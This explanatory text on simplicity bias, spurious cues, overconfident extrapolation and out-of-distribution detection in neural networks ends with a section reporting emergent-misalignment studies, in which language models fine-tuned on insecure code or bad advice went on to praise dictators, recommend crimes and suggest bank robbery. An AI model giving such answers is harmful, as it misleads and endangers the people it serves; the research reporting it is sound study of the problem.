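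To test whether the preference for simple functions affects generalisation, Mingard and colleagues varied its strength through the activation function, the formula that each unit of a network applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. σ hardly affects the preference with ReLU, the most common activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With tanh, an S-shaped curve, a larger σ weakens the preference.

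They trained tanh networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. When the true function was simple, the σ = 1 networks made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 ones. The difference shrank as the true function became more complicated, and both did poorly on the most complicated functions.

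The σ = 8 networks also favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. This isn't enough to make a random network likely to compute a simple function, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), all the functions of complexity K together have a probability proportional to 2^((1−α)K). At α = 1 the two effects cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity, which is close to what happened with σ = 1. At α = 0.8, a single function of complexity 100 would be 2^40 times less likely than one of complexity 50, but all the functions of complexity 100 together would be 2^10 = 1,024 times more likely than all those of complexity 50.

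Another test added a restriction bias by discarding every function above a chosen complexity. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the true function. As the limit rose above that, the random learner's error grew steadily, but the error of the σ = 1 networks hardly changed. Their preference for simple functions made the restriction almost unnecessary, even though they had no information about the true function's complexity.

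Changing σ could also affect training in ways unrelated to simplicity. To address this, Mingard and colleagues used untrained networks to predict the results of training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training data. The predictions closely matched the complexities of 1,000 trained networks for both values of σ.

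The evidence from images is less direct, because nobody can list all the functions of a network that classifies photographs. On MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, a larger σ again led to more errors, and on MNIST the difference shrank when a quarter or half of the training labels were random. Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger than usual, so their experiments test only the effect of weakening it. Whether simplicity explains generalisation is part of the older dispute about Occam's razor. An excessive preference for simplicity is easier to study when a data set contains both a simple cue and a complicated one.

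### A digit above a photograph

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such a data set by placing an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every image in one class had a zero above a car, and every image in the other had a one above a truck. The photographs alone were almost enough to tell the classes apart, since a network trained only to distinguish the cars from the trucks was right 95.4% of the time.

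Four standard image networks learned to classify the combined images perfectly. Shah and colleagues then scrambled one half of each test image at a time by replacing it with the same half of a randomly chosen image. They scored the networks by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking. Here, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Test images | Score of the four networks |
|---|---|
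| photograph scrambled | 1.00 |
| digit scrambled | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The networks made no use of the photographs. Scrambling the photograph also left their confidence almost unchanged, so it could not be used to detect when the two halves disagreed.

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of simplicity to support the intuition that a digit is simpler than a photograph. In a second set of experiments, each input was a list of numbers, and they counted the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary that used a cue as well as possible. Fewer pieces meant a simpler cue. The simplest cue needed one piece. The complicated cues alternated between positive and negative in bands, so a cue with seven bands needed six pieces. Networks relied only on the simplest cue even when 249 banded cues predicted the label equally well.

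The networks relied on the simple cue even when it was less accurate. In one experiment, the simple cue, a single cut, could be right only 95% of the time, while each seven-band cue was always right. The networks got 94% to 95% of new examples right, but only 50% when Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple cue. When the data did not include the simple cue, the same kinds of network learned the banded cues and got 100% right. Adding the simple cue therefore made the networks less accurate, even on new examples from the same source. The networks trained with it got more than 98% of their training examples right, which means that they had memorised most of the cases where the simple cue fails instead of learning a rule that covers them.

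A maximum-margin classifier would have used all 50 cues. Its margin would have been about √50, or seven, times as wide as with one cue, so flipping its prediction would have taken a much larger change to the input. The theorem that gradient descent finds the widest margin applies to linear classifiers, and Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn the simple cue even when this makes the margin narrower.

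Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there was no general definition of a feature, so researchers built these artificial data sets from images whose features were easy to separate. In a photograph of a duck, the bird and its background cues aren't clearly separated. The results therefore show that a network can ignore a good cue entirely, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

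The digit is also a shortcut only if the goal is to classify vehicles. Someone who wanted to read digits could use the same images and would regard the vehicle as the spurious cue. Because the two halves always agree in training, no amount of this data could show which one the user wants to classify.

### The data set size at which the cue changes

More data can help if the simple cue sometimes fails. Marty and colleagues used the two-part code of MDL to predict how much is necessary. Their images show handwritten digits, and the label records whether the digit is 5 or higher. Each image can carry three cues:

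- The digit's shape determines the label, except that random noise flips a chosen share of the labels.
- The digit's colour depends on the label and on which of two sources the image comes from. In one source, low digits are green and high digits are red. In the other, the colours are the other way round.
- A watermark of 32 pixels runs down the right-hand edge. Each source has its own bank of up to 100 random patterns, so a network that memorises the patterns can identify the source.

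Colour alone predicts the label only if one source supplies more images than the other. If one source supplies 75% of them, a rule based on colour is right 75% of the time. The watermark alone contains no information about the label, but the watermark and the colour together determine it exactly, even when noise has flipped it. Only the digit's shape would still be useful in a third source with different colours and watermarks.

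Marty and colleagues treat the network as if it chose the model with the lowest value of

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples and D is the excess cost per example. The excess cost is the average number of bits that the model uses to encode a label, beyond what the best possible predictions would need. They estimate L by prequential coding, with networks that train on data in which only one cue is informative. A cue therefore counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

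To illustrate the formula with invented values of L, suppose that a colour rule takes 20 bits, a shape rule 2,000 bits and a rule that combines watermark and colour 10,000 bits. The excess bits per label follow from the task. A colour rule that is right 75% of the time, and gives its answer a probability of 0.75, uses 0.415 bits when it is right and 2 bits when it is wrong, for an average of 0.811 bits per label. By the same calculation, a shape rule uses an average of 0.610 bits per label if noise has flipped 15% of the labels.

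| Setting | Model | L | D | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no label noise, 75% of images from one source, no watermark | colour | 20 | 0.811 | 831 | 16,246 |
| | shape | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 15% label noise, equal sources, watermarks | shape | 2,000 | 0.610 | 2,610 | 14,197 |
| | watermark and colour | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the first setting, the two totals are equal when N = (2,000 − 20)/0.811, or about 2,440. The colour rule has the lower total below that number of examples, and the shape rule has the lower total above it. In the second setting, the shape rule has the lower total up to N = 8,000/0.610, or about 13,100 examples, and the watermark rule does after that.

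The switching point depends on both the reliability and the complexity of the cues. If colour were right 90% of the time, the colour rule would need 0.469 extra bits per example and would still give the shorter total description up to about 4,220 examples. If a larger bank of watermarks took 20,000 bits to memorise, the shape rule would still give the shorter total description up to about 29,500 examples.

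Marty and colleagues compared predictions of this kind with real networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. They trained new networks on data sets of increasing size, then shuffled one cue at a time among the test images. The observed switching point was the data set size at which shuffling the new cue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across settings that varied in the amount of noise, mix of sources and number of watermarks. However, the networks moved from one cue to the other gradually, while the formula predicts a sudden change.

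This is a strong result, but L comes from training the same kind of network on one cue at a time, so it isn't independent of the networks it helps to predict. The correlation shows that how fast a network learns each cue separately predicts which one it will use when it could use either. It doesn't show that the cue it uses is simple by any standard that applies to all learners.

### Why more data can help and then harm

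In the first setting, encoding the colour rule's errors eventually takes more bits than its short description saves, as with the one-feature cut in the MDL example. In the second setting, more examples count against the shape rule because it can't predict the flipped labels. With enough data, memorising 100 watermarks takes fewer bits than it saves on those labels.

When new images come from the same two sources, the watermark rule classifies all of them correctly, compared with 85% for the shape rule, so ordinary cross-validation would favour it too. The watermark rule becomes unreliable on images from a third source, where the memorised patterns no longer identify anything and the colours may mean something different. In the experiment, reliance on digit shape peaked at intermediate sizes and then declined.

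Thus, for some range of data set sizes, the network may rely mainly on the cue that carries over to new sources. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can sometimes keep a network from learning cues peculiar to its training sources. This would be hard to do in practice, because finding the upper end of the range requires knowing which cues those are. Collecting examples from more varied sources seems safer, because it makes colour a less reliable guide to the label, so the network switches to shape after fewer examples. Marty and colleagues also suggest that earlier training on other data can make complicated cues, including the right one, easier to learn, but they didn't test this.

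Their models each use a separate set of cues, some of which predict the label perfectly. They acknowledge that real tasks usually involve many partly reliable cues that interact. A network may then blend several cues, so there may be no dominant cue or clear switching point. They kept the images and networks simple because estimating L takes a lot of computation. Every point on a learning curve requires training a new network from scratch.

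### Tasks that call for more complicated functions

A preference for simple functions can also be unsuitable when there is no spurious cue. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks where this happens by adapting the activation function to the data. They represented the function as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from scratch with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to reduce the error on validation examples. They measured the complexity of a trained network by how much its output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples.

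For classifying images, the learned functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smoother version already in wide use. Teney and colleagues suspect that ReLU and GeLU already suit image tasks because researchers developed these networks largely by trial and error on such tasks.

But when the network had to give the digit in an image as a number instead of choosing among ten categories, the learned activation functions were more jagged and clearly more accurate than ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complicated functions. On 16 tables of data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with learned activation functions did about as well as the trees. In a table, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, whereas very similar images usually have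 the same label. Simple functions were still best for some of the tables.

The gains were largest on arithmetic tasks. On addition modulo 27, a learned activation function reached high test accuracy about ten times as fast as ReLU. A single function learned on 22 such tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy across them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Teney and colleagues used only small networks. They also found that some networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy, so complexity can't be the only part of the bias that matters.

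In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) found that the best strength of the bias varies even among image tasks. They replaced ReLU in CLIP networks with a smoother function, which made the networks less sensitive to fine detail than to coarse shapes, and trained them further on CIFAR-10. In one network, this raised accuracy on a newer set of similar photographs from 90.2% to 92.3%. The same setting reduced accuracy from 41.2% to 26.6% under a standard attack that makes small, deliberate changes to the pixels.

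On photographs from wildlife cameras, less smoothing worked better. A transformer, which already preferred coarse shapes more strongly, did best on average when Chang and colleagues weakened that preference. They identified the best settings from the same test scores that they report, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The loss of accuracy under attack is much too large to result from selecting settings this way.

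### Changing the optimiser or the network

The choice of optimiser can determine which of two cues a network uses. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared Muon with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches. In a simplified linear network, gradient descent learns a pattern of strength s in a time proportional to 1/s, so a pattern of strength 4 takes a quarter as long as one of strength 1. A simplified version of Muon learns all patterns at the same speed and finishes each in a time proportional to √s, so the pattern of strength 4 takes twice as long as the one of strength 1.

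To test the effect of a spurious cue, they added a bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that depended on the digit. On test images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the shape of the digit, while the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. When they trained with a brighter pixel and tested on images without it, the Muon network did better. SGD concentrates on the strongest cue, which helps if that cue is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel. Earlier studies had concluded that SGD's simplicity bias is a disadvantage when there are spurious cues, but this experiment shows that the bias can help or hurt, depending on the data.

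Learning patterns one at a time can also help a network handle combinations it wasn't trained on. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small networks on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings of seven input types with seven output types. The same rule gave the correct answer for all 49. Networks trained with SGD learned that rule and handled the other 35 pairings correctly, but those trained with simplified Muon in effect memorised the 14.

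Changing the activation function can also change which cue a network learns. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, this time with ten classes. A ReLU network used only the digits, and its accuracy was at chance (10%) when only the photographs were informative. An activation function tuned for the photographs made the network use them more, but it was still less accurate than a network trained without the competing digits, and with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. The tuning also required validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so someone had to decide beforehand which cue the network should use.

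### Changing the data or the objective

The most direct remedy is to include more training examples in which the spurious cue is wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when a linear classifier favours the spurious cue. Suppose that the true cue has strength c, and that the spurious cue has strength s and agrees with the label in a share α of the examples. The classifier favours the spurious cue if

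s(2α − 1) > c.

The two sides are proportional to the weights the cues get after the first step of gradient descent, if all weights start at zero. Examples in which the spurious cue is right increase its weight and the others reduce it, which gives the factor α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. With s = 2 and c = 1, a spurious cue that is right 95% of the time gives 1.8 on the left, so the classifier starts by relying mainly on it. If we rebalance the data so that the spurious cue is right less than 75% of the time, the true cue gets more weight. At 70%, for example, the left side is 0.8.

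This condition describes early training. In this example the true cue separates the classes by itself, so if there is even one exception to the spurious cue, the maximum-margin boundary gives the spurious cue no weight. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, gradient descent would eventually reach that boundary, but it converges so slowly that training may stop long before then. If there are no exceptions, the classifier keeps using both cues however long it trains.

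Removing a spurious cue by changing the training objective is harder. Shah and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. On their artificial data, the networks became somewhat more robust by combining several simple cues, but they still ignored all the complicated ones.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes reversing Occam's razor for difficult problems. If engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, a very simple solution to it is suspicious. The method first trains a small network to detect whether the data contain a shortcut. It then trains a larger network, giving less weight to the examples that the small one learned easily. This makes sense for recognising objects in photographs, where trivial solutions have tended to work poorly. But some examples are easy because the right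 cue is simple, and the method would give those less weight too. On Shah's combined images, it would steer a network away from the digits even if the user wanted it to read them.

Another approach is to train several models and then choose one. In Shah's experiments, separately trained networks all relied on the same simple cue, so averaging them isn't enough. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a collection of models and kept one that had learned patterns ordinary training misses. Choosing that model requires information that the original training data may lack. For the combined images, a few labelled examples of a truck under a zero would be enough.

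## Inputs far from the training data

A truck under a zero combines two familiar halves in a new way. The point R = (−30, 40) is unfamiliar in a simpler way, because it is almost 50 units from the nearest training point. 1-NN, the maximum-margin line and the one-feature cut all still label R, and they would also label a point a million times further away.

### Travelling through R

Suppose an input moves from the origin in a straight line through R, so that after t units it is at (−0.6t, 0.8t).

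When t is large, the input's distance from a training point (a, b) is roughly t − (−0.6a + 0.8b). The nearest neighbour is therefore the training point furthest in the direction of travel. Here that is the negative point (0, 1), for which the term in brackets is 0.8. The largest value for a positive point is 0.4, at (2, 2). So 1-NN classifies the input as negative for all large t. The difference between the two distances approaches 0.4, while the distances themselves grow without limit.

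The maximum-margin line gives the moving input a score of 0.2t − 2, which turns positive at t = 10 and keeps rising. R is 5.66 units from the boundary, eight times the margin. If we turn scores into probabilities with the formula behind the logistic loss, R has a 99.97% probability of being positive. This is higher than the probability any training point gets for its own label, which is at most 88%.

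With a Gaussian kernel, only the intercept matters this far out. For the eight points, the intercept is exactly zero because a half-turn about (1.5, 0.5) maps the negatives onto the positives. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the rest of the score to zero, so the two labels are tied at R. Most data sets lack this symmetry, and the sign of the intercept then gives all distant inputs the same label, whatever their direction.

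The cut x₁ = 1.5 depends only on the first feature, so P = (1.4, 1) would stay negative even if its second feature rose to a billion.

| Rule | R = (−30, 40) | ten times as far, (−300, 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | negative, by 49.20 to 49.68 | negative, by 499.20 to 499.61 |
| maximum margin | positive, score 8 | positive, score 98 |
| Gaussian kernel | tied, score 0 | tied, score 0 |
| one-feature cut | negative | negative |

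Cross-validation can't choose between these answers, since no held-out point lies anywhere near R.

### ReLU networks along a ray

A ReLU unit replaces a negative weighted sum with zero. Along a ray from the origin, the weighted sum in a first-layer unit is mt + c, where t is the distance from the origin, so it changes sign at most once. Beyond the last of these sign changes, every first-layer output is a straight-line function of t. The same argument applies to each later layer in turn, so beyond some distance the network's output is also a straight-line function of t.

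Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this geometrically in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear within each. A ray can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so it eventually stays in one region.

Linear scores lead to extreme confidence because of the softmax, the usual formula for turning class scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total of the exponentials, so only the differences between scores matter. Suppose the scores of two classes rise by 0.3 and 0.2 per unit of distance. The gap is 1 after 10 units, 5 after 50 and 10 after 100, which gives confidences of 73%, 99.3% and 99.995%. Hein and colleagues prove that confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical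 weights in the outer region. A common correction divides all the scores by a constant, but this only increases the distance at which the same confidence appears.

To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images by a growing factor until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Multiplying can push pixels past the maximum brightness of a real image, so they also forced the pixels back into the valid range. Over 98% of the images still got more than 95% confidence from these networks.

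Without any scaling, the results were less extreme. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images, 82.5% on noise and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers. Its confidence should have fallen much further on the noise and house numbers, since none of those images belonged to any of its ten classes.

### Which functions continue correctly

A straight-line continuation is wrong for most functions. If a network learns x² from inputs between −3 and 3 and continues past 3 with the correct slope there, 6, it predicts 9 + 6 × 7 = 51 at x = 10, where the answer is 100. More examples from the same interval don't help. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), which fits this function with small ReLU networks, explains that extra data improve the positions of the bends inside the interval, but nothing in the data causes the network to bend outside it.

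Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that trained networks' predictions become nearly linear just outside the data, where fitted straight lines explained over 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope along a ray from the origin approaches its final value at a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The trained networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the features' absolute values, which has bends but is linear along every ray from the origin.

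Xu and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer network, given enough examples of a linear function, learns it everywhere if the source of the training data covers every direction from the origin. If one feature is always positive or always the same, the network can fit the data and still predict wrongly away from it. All eight of our points have a first feature of zero or more. A source limited to that half of the plane would fail the condition, and R lies in one of the missing directions.

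Extrapolation also depends on the activation function. Networks with tanh units could extrapolate a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, and two-layer networks with squaring units could extrapolate a quadratic. In both cases, the designer had in effect built the right shape into the network. Squaring networks with four layers failed, because each extra layer raises the order of the polynomial.

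### Networks that return to an average

Confidence can also fall as inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight collections of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisier photographs or sketches of the same objects. The predictions drifted towards a constant close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. With ten equally common classes, that guess is a probability of 10% for each class.

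Kang and colleagues' explanation is that the weights of a trained network respond strongly to only a few directions, and familiar inputs lie mostly along these. An unfamiliar input falls largely outside them, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the intercepts dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues removed the signal completely, the intercepts produced an output close to the best constant answer. Networks that predicted a number together with a margin of error gave larger margins on unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't fit the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

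Hein's theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, while Kang's experiments mostly changed the content of inputs whose size stayed within the normal range. A network could therefore become less confident as noise gradually replaces a photograph, then more confident when the noise is multiplied by eight. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions at normal sizes, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to cause errors.

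Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, connect the two patterns mathematically. They find that the predictions of very wide ReLU networks with many input features stay roughly constant for inputs of moderate size but can grow without limit for larger ones. A layer norm removes this growth by subtracting the mean of a layer's values and dividing by their standard deviation, so making an already huge input ten times larger has almost no effect. Ziomek and colleagues prove that, averaged over random starting weights, an infinitely wide network with one layer norm has bounded outputs whatever its training data. Hein's theorem doesn't apply to such a network because the division means it isn't piecewise linear.

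They tested this on proteins by training networks on small ones and predicting a structural measurement for larger ones. Networks with a layer norm explained about 50% of the variation among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for networks without one, although both explained about 60% among small proteins. Boundedness can't be the whole reason, because XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, also gives bounded predictions but explained only 27%. Bounded predictions can also be wrong, for instance when the true relationship is a rising straight line. A classifier with bounded scores can still be very confident, since a gap of 10 between two class scores means 99.995% confidence.

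Tabular foundation models, a third kind of network, can also predict a constant far from the training data, but for a different reason. They read a whole table of labelled examples and weight each row by its relevance to the new case. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that such a model makes the same prediction for all cases so remote that every row gets about the same weight. This resembles k-NN with k = n and is as accurate as always guessing one class.

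### Teaching a learner to abstain

If a network's output tends to return to a constant on unfamiliar inputs, its designer can try to make that constant safe. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, a random guess has an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant answer is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers, whose training did not encourage abstaining, almost never did. The method works only when the output returns to the constant, and nobody can yet fully explain when that happens.

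Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise. For half of each batch, they took noise images, searched near each one for the version that made the network most confident, and penalised that confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence fell from 82.5% to 10.0% on noise and from 80.0% to 26.3% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other objects in a similar style, it was still 76.4%. The training used only noise as its example of inputs far from the data, and photographs of unfamiliar objects don't resemble noise. The theorem also still held, since multiplying noise by 45 instead of 8 was typically enough to restore 99.9% confidence.

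Other methods limit the region assigned to a class. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) describes a version of the SVM that adds a second boundary parallel to the first. For the eight points, it might accept an input as positive only if x₁ + x₂ is between 2 and 5. It would then reject R, whose features add up to 10, but accept (−1000, 1003), because the strip between the two parallel lines never ends.

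With a Gaussian kernel, a support vector machine can limit each class to a bounded region around the training data. *Open-Set Support Vector Machines* (2016) proposes training each class's classifier to have a wide margin and a negative intercept. An input far from all the training data then gets a negative score from every classifier and counts as unknown. There is no proof that training can always find such a solution.

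*Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) reviews the most direct definition, which treats an input as unknown if it is more than a radius r from every training point. With r = 2, the rule accepts P and rejects Q and R. But if we divide the second feature by ten, the distance from Q to its nearest neighbour falls from 3.16 to 1.04, and the rule accepts Q.

### Distance to neighbours in an embedding

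For images, the distance has to come from an embedding. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used neighbour distances between raw pixels to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 and got an AUC of 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, gave the standard procedure:

1. Compute the embedding of every training image and divide it by its length.
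2. Do the same for the new image.
3. Find the distance from the new embedding to its k-th nearest training embedding.
4. Reject the image if this distance exceeds a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

The usual measure of failure is the false acceptance rate, the share of unfamiliar images that pass this threshold. On ImageNet, with k = 1,000 and an embedding trained to place images of the same class close together, the rate averaged 38.5% across four collections of unfamiliar images. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding is from the nearest class centre relative to the spread of the data, had a rate of 63.2% with the same kind of embedding.

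Without step 1, the false acceptance rate was about 61 percentage points higher, because familiar images tend to have longer embeddings, which puts them further from one another. However, dividing by length means that only direction counts. If we treated our plane as an embedding, R would become (−0.6, 0.8), which is 0.63 units from its nearest neighbour instead of 49.2, and moving R further out along its ray would not change that distance.

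The results also depend on the kind of unfamiliar image. With an ordinary ImageNet embedding, Sun's method accepted 11% of close-up textures but 78% of pictures of places. Researchers often distinguish near cases, which show new kinds of object in a familiar style, from far ones, which also differ in style, as *OpenOOD* (2022) does. Near cases are usually harder, but *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports the reverse for the energy score, a popular detector that combines all the class scores into one number. On a ConvNeXt-B network, its AUC was 0.65 for near images and 0.53 for far ones. Using the highest class probability instead gave 0.82 on the far images.

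In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built an especially hard test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 validation images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a small fish, a Denison barb, labelled "electric ray". These images were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, so differences in style give a detector little help. Across eight networks trained on ImageNet labels and 21 detectors, the lowest false acceptance rate was 64.4%. Every rate was still at least 51% after adding networks that match images with text and giving them lists of other possible labels.

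### What a detector measures

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas won't solve this. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes, and these may not include the features that distinguish a new class. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' embeddings overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Low confidence doesn't reliably identify new classes either, because a network can also have low confidence on a familiar photograph that contains several objects.

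Their argument is strongest for classifiers with few classes, since a network trained on a thousand classes is more likely to learn the features characteristic of dogs. Li and colleagues agree that larger networks and more varied training help, but find that detection improves slowly for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. Even when an embedding contains the necessary information, the detector has to use the right directions in it, and directions that helped detect one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

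*MOOD* (2026) tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs on networks that predict the properties of materials, in 264 settings. Every detector that had seen no unfamiliar examples had a median AUC within 0.01 of chance. In several settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar materials had an AUC close to 1, so the information needed to tell them apart was present. The networks' errors were larger on the unfamiliar materials in only 153 of the settings, so even a perfect detector would often have rejected predictions that were no worse than usual.

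A detector trained with some unfamiliar examples may learn to recognise only those. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted linear detectors to embeddings and tested them on new images from a collection used in the fitting and on a collection left out of it. They compared the detectors with a simple distance formula that needs no fitting.

| Familiar images | Detector | AUC, same collection | AUC, new collection |
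|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no fitting | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet | linear fit | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | no fitting | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-100 | linear fit | 0.945 | 0.747 |

About three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared on ImageNet, and the fitted detector did worse than the formula on CIFAR-100. Random folds have the same weakness when the source changes, and holding out whole collections reveals it in both cases.

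A detector could estimate how probable each input is under the training source, without using a classifier. Li and colleagues point out that this estimate depends on the choice of coordinates. If a length is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, no value is more unusual than another. But if we record the square of the length, the probability density is about 90 times higher at a length of 0.01 than at 0.9, so a length of 0.9 looks unusual.

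The choice of features can make a distant input coincide with a familiar one. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) trains networks to predict sin x from values of x between −π and π. A network given x itself has to extrapolate beyond that range, but one given the pair (sin x, cos x) does not, because x = 100 has the same coordinates as x ≈ −0.53. This is ideal if the function repeats, but a certain polynomial of degree nine differs from sin x by less than 0.01 over the whole training range and reaches about 2.7 trillion at x = 100. If the data came from that polynomial, the network given the pair would still predict about −0.5 at x = 100, and distance in the new coordinates would not show that the input was far from the training data.

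## Language models that generalise too far from narrow fine-tuning

Two rules can agree on all the training data and differ widely on other inputs. This problem arises for almost every prompt that a fine-tuned language model receives. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, then train it to act as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often a few thousand prompts, each with a response.

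Suppose every fine-tuning example pairs a request for code with code that contains a security flaw. One model that fits these examples writes insecure code and answers everything else as before, while another gives harmful answers on every subject. None of the examples is about medicine or money, so both models can have the same training loss, just as rules that disagree about P, Q and R all fit the eight training points. Most people would expect fine-tuning to produce the first model, since it leaves more of the original behaviour unchanged.

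### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, with "misaligned" meaning roughly harmful or unethical. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives their rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

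In the control experiment, the model learned to produce nearly identical vulnerable code, but the prompts presented the code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so what the model learned seemed to depend on the purpose that the examples implied.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice made it stronger. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training on incorrect answers in any one subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, it suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected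 about as much, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

### Later attempts to reproduce the effect

Other models also become misaligned after narrow training, but the rates vary widely. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates from 16.67% to 35.00% across its models and subjects. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on prompts outside the training subject. Their score for each behaviour is

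(rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence.

The result for Qwen3.8-27B may depend on the training method. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, a rank-1 correction has 10,240 adjustable numbers instead of 26 million. In Qwen3.8-27B, LoRA left a large part of the model's unusual architecture unchanged.

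In this comparison, training on the original insecure-code data set led to a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, averaged over the eight models, although the discrimination score on the broader test rose by 0.18. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the security-course control in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the security-course version 4.5% to 8.0%. A more sensitive measure of the first training step did show a difference in the expected direction, but it was only about 7% as large as the effect the two data sets shared.

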